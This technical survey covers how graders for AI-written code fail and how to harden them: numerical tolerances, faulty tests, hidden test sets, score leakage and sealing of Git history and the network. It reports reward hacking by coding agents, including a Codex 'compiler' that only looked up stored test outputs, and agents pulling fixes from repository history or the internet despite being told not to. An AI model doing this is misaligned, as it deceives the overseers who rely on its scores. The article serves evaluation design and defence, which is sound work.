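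If there is no trusted code, the harness can run several programs and accept the answer most of them return. This fails when the programs share a mistake. For example, Python's built-in rounding function turns 2.5 into 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. If the task requires halves to round up, three model-written programs that all use the built-in function will return the same wrong answer.

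Some tasks have many right answers. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that this is true of about a quarter of the problems on the contest site Codeforces. Such tasks need a validity checker, which tests the output against the rules of the task. If the task is to find any route between two towns, the checker confirms that every road exists and that the route starts and ends in the right places. A checker can't detect a breach of a rule that its author forgot. Incomplete transaction schedules passed one checker because its author forgot to require that schedules be complete.

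Language models can write these checkers. *Solvita* (2026) instructs a model to write checkers that never read a stored answer. If a problem has only one right answer, the checker finds it by brute force on small inputs. *CodeContests+* reports that model-written checkers fail mostly on problems with many right answers, and that they reject right answers more often than they accept wrong ones. *AutoCode* (2025) has a model write three checkers, runs each on 40 cases with expected verdicts, and keeps the most accurate. The model also writes the cases, so if it misreads the problem, the cases may share the checkers' mistake.

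The last kind of oracle checks a relation between outputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces this method, called metamorphic testing, to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. For example, negating a number should leave its square unchanged. The harness can check this on millions of inputs without knowing a single square, but it can't detect a mistake that preserves the relation. A program that returns |x| instead of x² always passes. Adding the rule that doubling x quadruples the answer catches that program but still accepts 5x². One stored answer, that the square of 1 is 1, catches 5x². (A round-trip check is also a relation of this kind.)

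The relation itself may be wrong. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) notes that testers often guess their relations, and that optimization is unusual in having many that can be proved. For instance, removing a constraint from a cost-minimization problem can never raise the lowest achievable cost.

Tools that test deep-learning libraries mostly check such relations or whether different implementations agree. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* cites a benchmark in which seven of these tools together caught only 6.5% of real bugs, though weak inputs may have contributed as much as weak oracles.

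### Numerical tolerance

An oracle that compares rounded numbers also needs a tolerance. PyTorch's standard comparison accepts an output x, given the reference value y, if

|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, allows a fixed error, and the relative tolerance, rtol, allows an error that grows with the size of the correct value. Recent versions of KernelBench set both to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers and 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers. When both are 0.01, the allowed error is 1.01, or about 1%, for a correct value of 100, but for a correct value of 0.001 it is about 0.01, which is ten times the value itself.

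If a candidate returns zero, its error is |y|, so it passes whenever |y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|. At 0.01 this covers every correct value up to about 0.0101. In September 2026, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, looked for KernelBench tasks whose correct outputs are all this small. They found four among the first 60 single-operation tasks:

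| Task | Largest correct output | All zeros pass at 0.01? | All zeros pass at 0.0001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | yes | yes |
| Frobenius normalization | 0.00004 | yes | yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | yes | no |
| L2 normalization | 0.0068 | yes | no |

Each row in the softmax task has 393,216 values that sum to 1, so the average value is about 0.0000025, or about 1/4,000 of the 16-bit tolerance.

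Two model-written softmax kernels had passed because of this. One divided each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so its rows added up to 384 instead of 1. It was scored at 1.741 times the baseline speed, and Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result for two days. The other wrote only 0.3% of its output and was scored at 283 times the baseline speed. Agarwal and colleagues investigated it only because no kernel could move the data that fast. Neither kernel came from a search optimizing against the check.

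Lowering the tolerance to 0.0001 would have caught the chunked kernel, whose values are wrong by about 0.001, but an all-zero output would still pass. Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring the error relative to the size of the whole output, which gives an all-zero output an error of 100%, well above their limit of 2%. They also check that the fraction of nonzero values is similar to the reference's, and that properties such as softmax rows adding up to 1 hold. They say that any one of these checks catches both kernels, but the chunked kernel appears to fill its whole output, so the check on nonzero values should miss it.

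The row-sum check isn't enough on its own either, because a kernel that ignored its input and returned 1/393,216 everywhere would pass it. The relative-error check would catch that kernel, since its relative error on the benchmark's inputs would be about 28%.

This mistake is easy to repeat. In one of the 12 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues built themselves, the largest correct output was initially only 1.25 times the tolerance.

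In *Measuring the Checker*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) planted small faults in correct kernels for 188 KernelBench tasks to measure how many a tolerance of 0.01 misses. They kept the 7,384 faults that at least one valid input could expose, and the standard check missed 16.9% of them. It missed 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign in place of a minus, but 78.6% of precision faults, such as storing a result in 16 bits instead of 32. They also found that in KernelBench-Verified, the stricter version, the rescaled inputs raised the detection rate by 4.0 percentage points and the tighter tolerance raised it by another 4.5.

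### When the oracle rejects correct code

Tightening the tolerance eventually causes false rejects. For example, suppose two programs add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and −100 on a computer that keeps three significant digits. The exact answer is 0.8. The first program adds from left to right, so 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again, and the total is 0. The second program adds the two small numbers first and gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101, and finally 1. Both programs add the right numbers and round correctly, but if one were the reference, any tolerance much below 1 would reject the other.

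A relative tolerance doesn't help here. The rounding errors depend on the size of the numbers being added, but the tolerance, rtol·|y|, depends on the size of the total, which can be close to zero. Du and colleagues saw this on sums of 4,096 terms. Multiplying inputs of mixed sign by 300 made a correct kernel's error exceed the tolerance, while much larger inputs of a single sign did not. They also rebuilt a published random-testing method that draws numbers of widely varying size, and it rejected correct kernels 107 times.

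Setting the tolerance from the measured errors of correct kernels is only a partial solution, because errors on one set of inputs predict errors on another poorly. Sarkar proposed setting it at 1.5 times the 95th percentile of the measured errors. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) reports that this raised detection in Sarkar's tests from 73.2% to 82.4%, with 20 false rejects in 1,882 runs. When Shi applied the same rule to kernels from three widely used libraries, it flagged between 31% and 41% of later correct runs.

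Programmers often loosen a test when it rejects correct code. Shi searched the histories of 11 kernel libraries and estimates that changes loosening a tolerance outnumber those tightening one by about 2.5 to 1. One test in Liger has an absolute tolerance of 10,000. A test in vLLM, a library for running language models, mostly used 0.5 for both its absolute and relative tolerances while a bug was corrupting the outputs.

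### A tolerance for each output

*Beyond atol and rtol*, published in October 2026, proposes calculating a separate tolerance for every number in the output. The tester writes a reference that specifies the number format at each step, such as 16-bit inputs, a 32-bit running total and a 16-bit result. Shi's tool, numoracle, runs this reference in 64-bit arithmetic. For each value, it also calculates a bound on the rounding error that a correct kernel could accumulate, whatever order it adds the numbers in.

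In the worst case, every rounding error in a sum of n numbers pushes in the same direction, and the error bound grows in proportion to n. By default, numoracle assumes that the errors average out to zero, so its bound grows with √n. For 4,096 numbers, √n is 64. The tool multiplies this by a safety factor, which is about 7.7 for a million outputs and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, giving a bound about an eighth of the worst-case one. A separate check computes which stored values correct rounding could have produced. This helps catch kernels that cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.

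Shi tested 13 operations from Liger, Unsloth and vLLM, with 124 planted faults that changed the output. A fault counts as caught only if the oracle also accepts the correct kernel on the same input. Adding up the results for the three libraries gives:

| Oracle | Faults caught (of 124) | Correct runs flagged (of 3,600) |
|---|---|---|
| numoracle | 116 | 0 |
| A formula based on number format and sum length | 83 | 646 |
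| atol = rtol = 0.01 | 76 | 208 |
| PyTorch's default tolerances | 59 | 1,210 |

The tool also raised no false alarms in 30,000 runs of harmless variants, such as kernels that add in a different order. For comparison, Shi tried 400 ways of tuning fixed tolerances. Those that flagged at most 1% of correct Liger runs on every group of inputs caught at most 31 of Liger's 53 faults, while numoracle caught 50. A tolerance chosen using all the faults and correct runs caught 52, but it flagged 70% of correct runs on rows where a kernel has to divide by a number close to zero.

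Three of the eight missed faults put a small constant in the wrong place. One of them changed ordinary outputs by about one part in a million, which is less than the expected rounding error. Inputs near zero exposed all three, so even a very good oracle needs test inputs that make the fault visible.

The check typically takes about 80 times as long as the kernel, though only around 10 milliseconds. On inputs with a very wide range of sizes, about 7% of the correct runs were inconclusive.

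All of these kernels came from established libraries, so the results don't show how well the method works inside a search. The operator would have to fix the number formats in advance, because a candidate could otherwise widen its tolerance by declaring its own formats.

A tolerance can't express some requirements. Shah and Shrestha checked 2,638 model-written kernels that another system had accepted, and 39.5% of them failed at least one check that involves no tolerance, such as whether repeated runs give identical output. Most of the failures (868 of 1,043) came from one check, which put infinities and NaNs in the input and required the output to have them in the same places as PyTorch's. Without that check, the failure rate falls to 8.7%.

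Whether those 868 kernels are wrong depends on whether the task includes invalid inputs. There is a good case for including them if the kernel will be used in training, because a NaN is often the first sign of a problem, and a kernel that replaces it with an ordinary number hides that problem.

### Tasks that can't separate right from wrong

For some tasks, the correct outputs themselves are the problem. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, encountered this when it used KernelBench in early 2025. Its *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports removing 45 of the 250 tasks, while the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which maintains the benchmark, puts the number at 43.

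METR removed tasks whose outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, because rounding errors could outweigh the answer. It also removed tasks whose outputs barely changed from one random seed to the next, since a candidate could pass by returning an old answer. For example, the average of a softmax over n values is always 1/n, because the softmax outputs add up to 1. It also removed tasks whose outputs were nearly uniform along one dimension, which made them unrealistically easy to compute quickly. METR repaired some tasks instead of removing them, for example by varying the spread of the inputs so that the average over a huge array would change from run to run.

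The Stanford lab also preferred repairs, and replaced a task only if it couldn't be fixed. One kind of task averaged each row down to a single number before applying a softmax, so the output was always 1. The lab reordered the operations. But it also enlarged many arrays to make the timings more reliable, and lengthening a softmax row makes every correct output smaller. In 2026, an output of all zeros could still pass the softmax task.

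In two other tasks, the reference fails its own test. Du and colleagues ran each reference in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, and the results differed by more than the tolerance. One reference produces values as large as 10^20, and the other's two results differ by up to 0.74. A 32-bit candidate's score on either task therefore doesn't show whether the candidate is correct.

An operator can find many of these tasks before a search by checking whether the oracle rejects wrong outputs, such as all zeros or the answer to a different random input. Comparing the reference with a 64-bit version of itself will find the unstable ones.

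### When the tests are wrong

Tests for ordinary software have a similar problem, because the test code can contain mistakes. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) audited 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix reported problems in open-source Python projects. In 14 of the 49, the existing tests accepted a patch known to be wrong.

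Rajan then tried to repair 11 tasks automatically. A language model wrote extra tests to block the wrong patches, and a judge read each test and decided whether it would work. According to the judge, this repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. But when Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, only one worked, six failed on the known-good solution, and one could not run. One of the six checked that the function "escape" turned HTML codes into ordinary characters, when it does the opposite.

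The remedy was a gate that runs each new test on the known-good solution before it goes to the judge. The gate adds the test to the project's own test file, applies the known-good solution, and runs that test alone. If the test fails, the gate discards it and the model writes another. In June 2026, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a decisive result (61.9%) failed on the known-good solution. With retries, the system repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, again according to the judge, and the cost fell from $5.57 to $3.60.

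A test that only confirms that the program starts will pass this gate because it succeeds on the known-good solution, but it will succeed on most wrong ones too. The harness should therefore also run each new test on a known wrong solution and require the test to fail. Rajan had wrong patches available but left this decision to the judge, so the count of 9 repaired tasks is less certain than the count of 65 failures. Weak tests are common even in finished benchmarks. *CodeAssay* (2026) reports an audit of 138 coding tasks in which reviewers could write an incorrect program that passed the tests for 59 of them.

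The gate also accepts tests that are too narrow. As *TestJack* (2026) points out, a known-good solution includes choices that the task leaves open, and a test that requires those choices will pass the gate. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a task whose tests import a helper function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails. Other tests are too wide, because they check behavior that the known-good solution provides but the description doesn't ask for.

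OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Of these, 35.5% had tests that were too narrow and 18.8% had tests that were too wide. The rates for the whole benchmark are probably lower, because the audit selected tasks that o3 often failed. OpenAI recommended switching to the newer SWE-Bench Pro, but its *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark are broken too.

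Strengthening a test suite can tie it more closely to one particular solution. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS project generated stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified using the known-good patches. In 53 of the 500 tasks, some new tests depended on details of those patches, and the team had to revise or remove those tests.

One way to catch narrow tests is to run each new test on several correct solutions that work differently and keep it only if all of them pass. He and colleagues do something similar, using up to eight human solutions to confirm each expected output. Using several solutions also helps when the known-good solution has a bug, since checking against that solution alone would discard any test that correctly exposed the bug.

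An average score can hide these defects. After the *CodeAssay* audit, 83 programs that had passed now failed, and 87 that had failed now passed. These changes affected 9% of all verdicts, but the overall pass rate moved only from 91.0% to 91.2%. A search acts on individual verdicts, so before the audit it would have kept the 83 wrong programs and discarded the 87 correct ones.

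## Hidden test sets

Even a perfect oracle judges only the inputs it receives, and a search can fit its candidates to those inputs. Hidden tests reveal this as a gap between two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

A sorting program that contains three stored answers and nothing else passes all three visible lists and fails every new one, so its gap is 100 points. (This assumes the candidate cannot find the hidden answers in a file or online, which is a separate problem.)

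A small gap can mean that a model fails both the visible and the hidden tests, so readers also need the hidden pass rate to interpret it. *hacktrace* (2026) reports ten training runs under one setting. Seven ended with a model that passed the visible tests at least 90% of the time and the full set less than 2% of the time. Two others collapsed and passed nothing, which gave them a gap of zero.

### Overfitting in program repair

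Researchers were measuring this gap before language models could write useful code. Automated repair tools create many patches for a buggy program and keep one that passes the tests. GenProg, an early and well-known tool, generates patches by mutation and recombination. Gabor and colleagues recount that GenProg once got a sorting program to pass its tests by making it return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

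*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, on buggy programs from an introductory programming class. The assignments were tiny, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and the researchers generated the other with a tool that analyzes a correct solution and looks for inputs that exercise every branch.

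The repair tools used the instructor's tests, and the team scored the patches on the generated ones. The median patch passed 100% of the visible tests and 75% of the hidden ones. If a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was at least as likely to break something as to fix something. The number and origin of the visible tests both affected overfitting. Patches overfitted more when the tools had only a subset of the visible tests, and much more when the team swapped the two suites and gave the tools the generated tests.

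Other early measurements were worse. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study in which 73% to 81% of patches overfitted and another in which the rates for three tools were between 92% and 98%. These figures count every patch that is wrong anywhere, so they can't be compared with the 75%.

Language models do better, but the problem remains. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra et al., 2025) used 449 real bug reports from Python projects. Such reports rarely come with a test, so a model wrote one from each report. Of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed the model-written test, 50 (21.8%) failed the project's own tests, which were hidden. For GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0%) failed. Faults in the model-written tests may have caused some of these failures, but the team did not try to separate them from faults in the patches.

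One bug concerned how the web framework Django displays stored data. The model-written test checked a single value, {"foo": "bar"}. After seeing that test, the model wrote a patch that converted the value to JSON, a standard text format, and displayed nothing if the conversion failed. The hidden tests included a value that JSON cannot represent, which Django should still display. In all, 22 more of Claude's patches passed the visible test after being revised against it, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests.

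### SpecBench

Zhao and colleagues designed SpecBench to measure the gap. Its 30 tasks ask an agent to build a whole system, from a JSON parser (about 1,500 lines in the reference implementation) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The 1,779 visible tests check one feature at a time, and the 2,783 hidden tests combine features. The team ran Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode (an open-source agent that can use many models) with three search methods, for about 2,000 runs.

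Visible scores were almost always close to 100%, so they hardly separated strong models from weak ones, while hidden scores did. Models that did better on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but even the best models had some gap. Claude Code's visible scores were nearly identical under all three search methods, with gaps of 43 to 48 points. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap and in several settings widened it.

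The gap also tends to be larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rises by about 27 points (28 in the abstract) for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines.

This trend is a poor guide to any particular task. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The 2,000 runs also come from just 30 tasks, so a few large, difficult tasks could produce much of the slope. Some gaps are also coarse because the task has few hidden tests. The SQL database task has 11, so each test changes the pass rate by about nine percentage points.

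The most extreme case was a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, the compiler already on the machine, and saved their outputs in a table 2,900 lines long. Its own "compiler" computed a short fingerprint of the source code it received, looked up the saved output, and emitted a program that printed it. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler:

| Candidate | Lines of code | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
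|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real compiler | 7,900 | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Table of saved outputs | 2,900 | 97% | 0% | 97 points |

The search ranked candidates by visible score, so it returned the table. Running the hidden tests on both would have reversed the order.

### Hacking or inability

Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking. They argue that a genuine solution would have no gap, because the hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification and the reference implementation passes both suites. This shows that a program with a gap is defective, but not that the visible tests caused the defect. A mediocre programmer who had never seen those tests would also do better on simple queries than on queries that join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups.

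Several of the team's own results fit this objection. Weaker models have larger gaps, as they would if inability caused the gaps. Deliberate exploits were rare among the programs the team inspected, and most failures came from features that did not work together or from missed edge cases.

The team also added combined-feature tests to the visible suite. This should have closed the gap if the agents could build a coherent system and only lacked a reason to. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

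The clearest evidence comes from a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using a large suite of test programs from the GCC project. Nobody had optimized the compiler against SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice, instead of reporting an error. Zhao and colleagues describe this as reward hacking too, because the GCC suite tested only valid programs. That is a very broad use of the term, since the compiler lacks a feature that its tests didn't cover, and the gap reflects a difference between the two suites.

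A third set of tests would separate the two explanations. Let V be the visible pass rate, H the hidden pass rate, and F the pass rate on new tests of the same kind as the visible ones. Then

V − H = (V − F) + (F − H).

The first part measures how closely the program fits those particular visible tests, and the second measures how much harder the hidden tests are for it. The table of saved outputs would fail on any new program, so F is about zero and all 97 points fall in the first part. The database with a separate handler for each feature would probably pass new single-feature queries, so most of its 65 points fall in the second. SpecBench has no third set like this, but a harness could easily include one.

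Even a large first part can come from overfitting without any cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore used a monitor to look for constant answers and values copied from the visible tests. It counted only confirmed cases and reported them as a share of the solutions that passed the visible tests, because dividing by all solutions would give a model that never passes any tests a cheating rate of zero.

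### Hidden tests from the same pool

Hidden tests were much less useful in EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues' set of programming-contest problems. For each problem, they held back a random 30% of the existing tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Three agents made 435 submissions on the 145 problems whose tests matched the problem statement. Among these submissions, the hidden tests caught only two hacks, along with the three heuristics and four honest failures mentioned earlier. Three more heuristics, all by Claude Code, passed every hidden test because their problem's tests were badly distributed.

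The team also had GPT-5 judge whether the submissions from two of the agents were legitimate. On the same 145 problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no illegitimate submissions that the team knew of. The team concluded that hidden tests added little beyond the GPT-5 judge and left them out of its later experiments.

The contrast with SpecBench comes mostly from how each team drew its hidden tests. A random split puts the same kinds of test in the visible and hidden sets, which is enough to expose stored answers. *X-Coder* (2026) examined 700 contest solutions by a model trained with reinforcement learning and found 60 with hardcoded samples or constant guesses. Of these, 59 failed every hidden test, and the other contained a correct algorithm alongside its unused stored answers.

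A random split does little to expose a program that is wrong only where the pool has few tests. Suppose a problem has 30 tests, the split hides nine, and a heuristic fails only one of the 30. That test has a 30% chance of being hidden. Otherwise it is visible, and the agent can keep editing until the program passes it. If the heuristic passes all 30, no split can expose it. A random split estimates V − F and leaves out F − H, while SpecBench measures their sum, V − H.

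The comparison with the judge is also weaker evidence against hidden tests than it looks. It rests on 12 confirmed cases of misbehavior, and the team did not read every submission that no method had flagged. Contest solutions are short, which makes them easy to judge. The comparison measured hack detection, so the four honest failures counted as false alarms. A harness should reject those programs too, but a judge looking only for cheating would let them through. Hidden tests cost less to run than a judge, and persuasive text planted in a candidate's code can't affect their results.

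Two kinds of test are worth holding back. A random share of the ordinary tests exposes memorized answers. A set from another source, such as tests that combine features or that someone else wrote from the specification, shows whether the program works beyond the kinds of cases in the visible suite.

### How scores leak the hidden set

Keeping the contents of a test secret isn't enough if the search receives the score. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, each with an 80% chance of passing any given test, and scores them all on the same 100 hidden tests. By luck alone, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best of the 1,000 will score about 92%. On 100 new tests, that candidate would be expected to score 80% again. No candidate has seen a test or cheated. (The calculation assumes that the candidates pass and fail independently. Candidates descended from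 the same parent tend to fail the same tests, which leaves less room for luck.)

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse. It affects any procedure that picks the best of many noisy scores. An evolutionary search repeats it in every generation by building on the lucky winners.

Scores can also reveal the answers. If each of 100 hidden tests has a yes-or-no answer and the harness reports the exact number correct, a submitter can change one answer and see from the score which choice was right. Repeating this for each test recovers the whole set in about 100 further submissions. This is a concern in machine-learning contests, where entrants can usually see the test questions but not the answers. In a code search the questions are normally hidden too, which makes extraction slower but still possible, as shown by the agent that tried to work out a hidden input size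 from reported speedups.

If test results feed back into the search for a program, the program can overfit the tests even when their contents are hidden. Smith and colleagues studied programs by students who could see only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed. The students' final programs overfitted those tests about as much as the repair tools' patches did.

Cutting the feedback to a single bit doesn't cure the problem either. Ahmed and colleagues repeated their revision experiment but told the model only whether its patch had passed:

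| Model | Newly passing patches that failed hidden tests, model sees the test | Same, model sees only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14 of 22 | 8 of 14 |
| GPT-4o | 13 of 22 | 11 of 16 |

The samples are too small to show which condition is better, but overfitting clearly survived.

In practice, tests are often only partly hidden. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models speed up C programs. Its testing agent withholds the full test cases to make reward hacking less likely, but it reports which tests failed. The team noticed no reward hacking in the models' reasoning. The search also made at most 72 attempts per program in the largest setting, which limited how much information could leak through the scores.

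### Rationing the feedback

Statisticians have worked out ways to answer many questions from one hidden set while limiting the leak. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Applied to code, it would work like this:

1. The harness computes the candidate's visible and hidden pass rates and compares them, with a little random noise in the comparison.
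2. If the two are close, it returns the visible rate, which the search already knows.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden rate with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a threshold of 10 points, a candidate that scores 90% on visible tests and 87% on hidden ones receives a score of 90%. The table of saved compiler outputs receives a score near zero. The search receives information about the hidden set mainly when a candidate has overfitted.

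The method assumes that both sets come from the same distribution, so it would suit a random split like EvilGenie's. With hidden tests as hard as SpecBench's, nearly every candidate would exceed the threshold, and the budget would soon run out. Even under ideal conditions, the number of bad hypotheses that a reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of its size, according to *The Generic Holdout* (2018). Ignoring constants, 100 hidden tests could handle about 10,000 overfitted candidates, and a large evolutionary search can produce more than that.

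*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler mechanism, designed to make public rankings in machine-learning contests trustworthy. The mechanism stores the best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, it reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old one. For example, with a step of 5 points and a best score of 80%, it returns "80%" for a submission that scores 84% and for one that scores 60%.

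This works because the search can hear very little. Scores run from 0 to 100%, so with 5-point steps there can be at most about 20 announcements, however many candidates the search submits. Blum and Hardt count the possible sequences of announcements, which limits how many different candidates the feedback could ever lead to. They then apply the usual bound for testing a fixed list of that length. With k submissions and n hidden tests, the error in the announced best score is at most on the order of

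(log k / n)^(1/3).

If the contest announces every score, as the site Kaggle did with some rounding and a limit on submissions, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Going from a thousand submissions to a million multiplies that square root by about 32 but raises the Ladder's error bound by only about 26%.

The Ladder does not prevent candidates from scoring well by luck. On the 100 tests in the earlier example, a Ladder with 5-point steps would usually still report a best score of 90% for candidates whose true rate is 80%. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do much better, because with k candidates and n tests the error must be at least on the order of (log k / n)^(1/2), even if the candidates ignore the feedback. More tests reduce this error. With 10,000 hidden tests instead of 100, the best of the 1,000 candidates would score about 81.3%.

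Real contestants may overfit less than these worst cases allow. When Blum and Hardt replayed the submissions from a Kaggle contest, they saw little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. An automated search is probably closer to the worst case, because it submits far more candidates than a human team and uses the scores directly to choose what to try next.

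The protection also weakens if one participant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of hidden data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel searches that pool their results are equivalent to several accounts held by one participant, so they should share one Ladder.

### Scoring once

The safest use of a hidden set is to score a single candidate on it after the search has ended. Kaggle does something similar by using one part of its test data for the public ranking during a contest and the rest for the final ranking.

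*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to agents that improve other agents. A language model rewrites the scaffold (the code that provides tools and manages steps) of a second, fixed model for up to 20 rounds, and can test each version on 160 visible tasks. The evaluators then freeze the final version and score it on 448 hidden tasks. *Evo-Bench* splits the tasks rather than the tests for one task, but the same principle applies to a single program.

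The team divided the tasks at random within each level of difficulty, so the hidden ones should be no harder than the visible ones. Even so, all nine models had a lower hidden score than visible score:

| Model rewriting the scaffold | Best visible score so far, averaged over the run | Final hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.1 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.4 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51.0 | 43.5 |
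| Qwen3.7-Max | 49.3 | 41.5 |

The visible column averages in the weaker early rounds, so it is lower than the best visible score. Not all of the drop is overfitting, because some models made their scaffolds worse in later rounds and the evaluators scored the last version, not the best. Most of the improvement also carried over to the hidden tasks, where the original scaffold scored 29.7 and a set of scaffolds built by people scored 47.5.

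Many self-improvement loops don't include a final evaluation on a separate test set. *MAGNET* (2026) describes one that uses the same evaluation set to find errors, choose the best model and decide when to stop. The paper warns that this risks overfitting and recommends using a separate set to report final results.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* proposes a partial substitute for hidden tests when there are too few tests to set some aside. After the search, the evaluator fixes a shortlist of candidates and splits the tests at random many times. For each split, the evaluator picks the best candidate on one part and scores it on the other, then averages the scores across splits. This corrects for luck in choosing from the shortlist. The guarantee takes the shortlist as given, so it doesn't correct for any overfitting to the same tests during the search.

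A single score on a frozen candidate is unbiased but can be imprecise. With 100 hidden tests and a true pass rate of 80%, the score will usually fall between 72% and 88%. An operator who sees a disappointing score, adjusts the search and runs it again passes information from the hidden set to the search. Another score on the same tests would no longer be unbiased, so the next final score needs new hidden tests.

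## Keeping tests and answers away from the code being graded

A hidden test is useful only if neither the model nor the code it writes can access the test, the expected answer or the score. The harness has to block the model and its code separately, because an agent with a command line can search for the answer while it works, and the code it submits can search for it when the harness runs that code.

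There are five main routes: the repository's history, the network, the file system, memory that the candidate shares with the harness, and the file that holds the reward. (Reported scores can leak hidden inputs too, as described earlier.)

### Repository history

Many coding tasks come from bugs that a public project has already fixed. The task's author copies the project and resets it to the last version before the fix, called the base commit. But Git, which records a project's versions, usually keeps the later ones. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that resetting a project or deleting a branch only moves or removes pointers, and the later versions stay on disk until a clean-up command deletes them. An agent that finds the later versions can copy the fix.

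For a bug fix, the harness can keep the history up to the base commit. It deletes every branch and tag that leads to a later commit, then purges all unreachable objects. This isn't enough when the task is to rewrite a feature that the task author removed from the code, because older versions also contain the feature. *AuraForge* (2026) reports 5,174 runs on such tasks in which agents had the project history and network access, and the prompt forbade retrieving the original code. Agents retrieved it anyway in 16% of runs, mostly from the history. Hiding the commits that held the original code didn't stop them, so the team now supplies each project as a single commit with no history.

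Removing Git history can break builds. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a protocol that keeps older version tags because some projects' build systems read the version number from Git.

### The network

If the fix is public, an agent with internet access can download it. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes agents that learned to do this during reinforcement learning, even after the team had removed the later commits. The agents needed the network to install packages and read documentation, so the team kept it on and blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git" or "curl". The team checked manually and found that this effectively eliminated the hacking.

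A rule that matches text will miss other routes to the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from Xiaomi, describes an agent that had to fix a bug in the testing tool pytest. The agent installed a newer release and looked for the fix in its source code. The install command contains no repository link, so the Qwen rule would have allowed it.

It is safer to block all network connections except those to a short list of addresses, and safest to install everything the task needs in advance and then disconnect the machine.

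### Cursor's before-and-after scores

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, measured how much these two routes inflate scores. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes the sealed harness:

1. Before the agent starts, the harness deletes the Git history and creates a new repository with one commit.
2. While the agent works, a proxy refuses every network connection except those to listed package registries.
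3. At scoring time, the harness restores the original history so that the tests run normally.

| Model | Benchmark | Standard harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (highest setting) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
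| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

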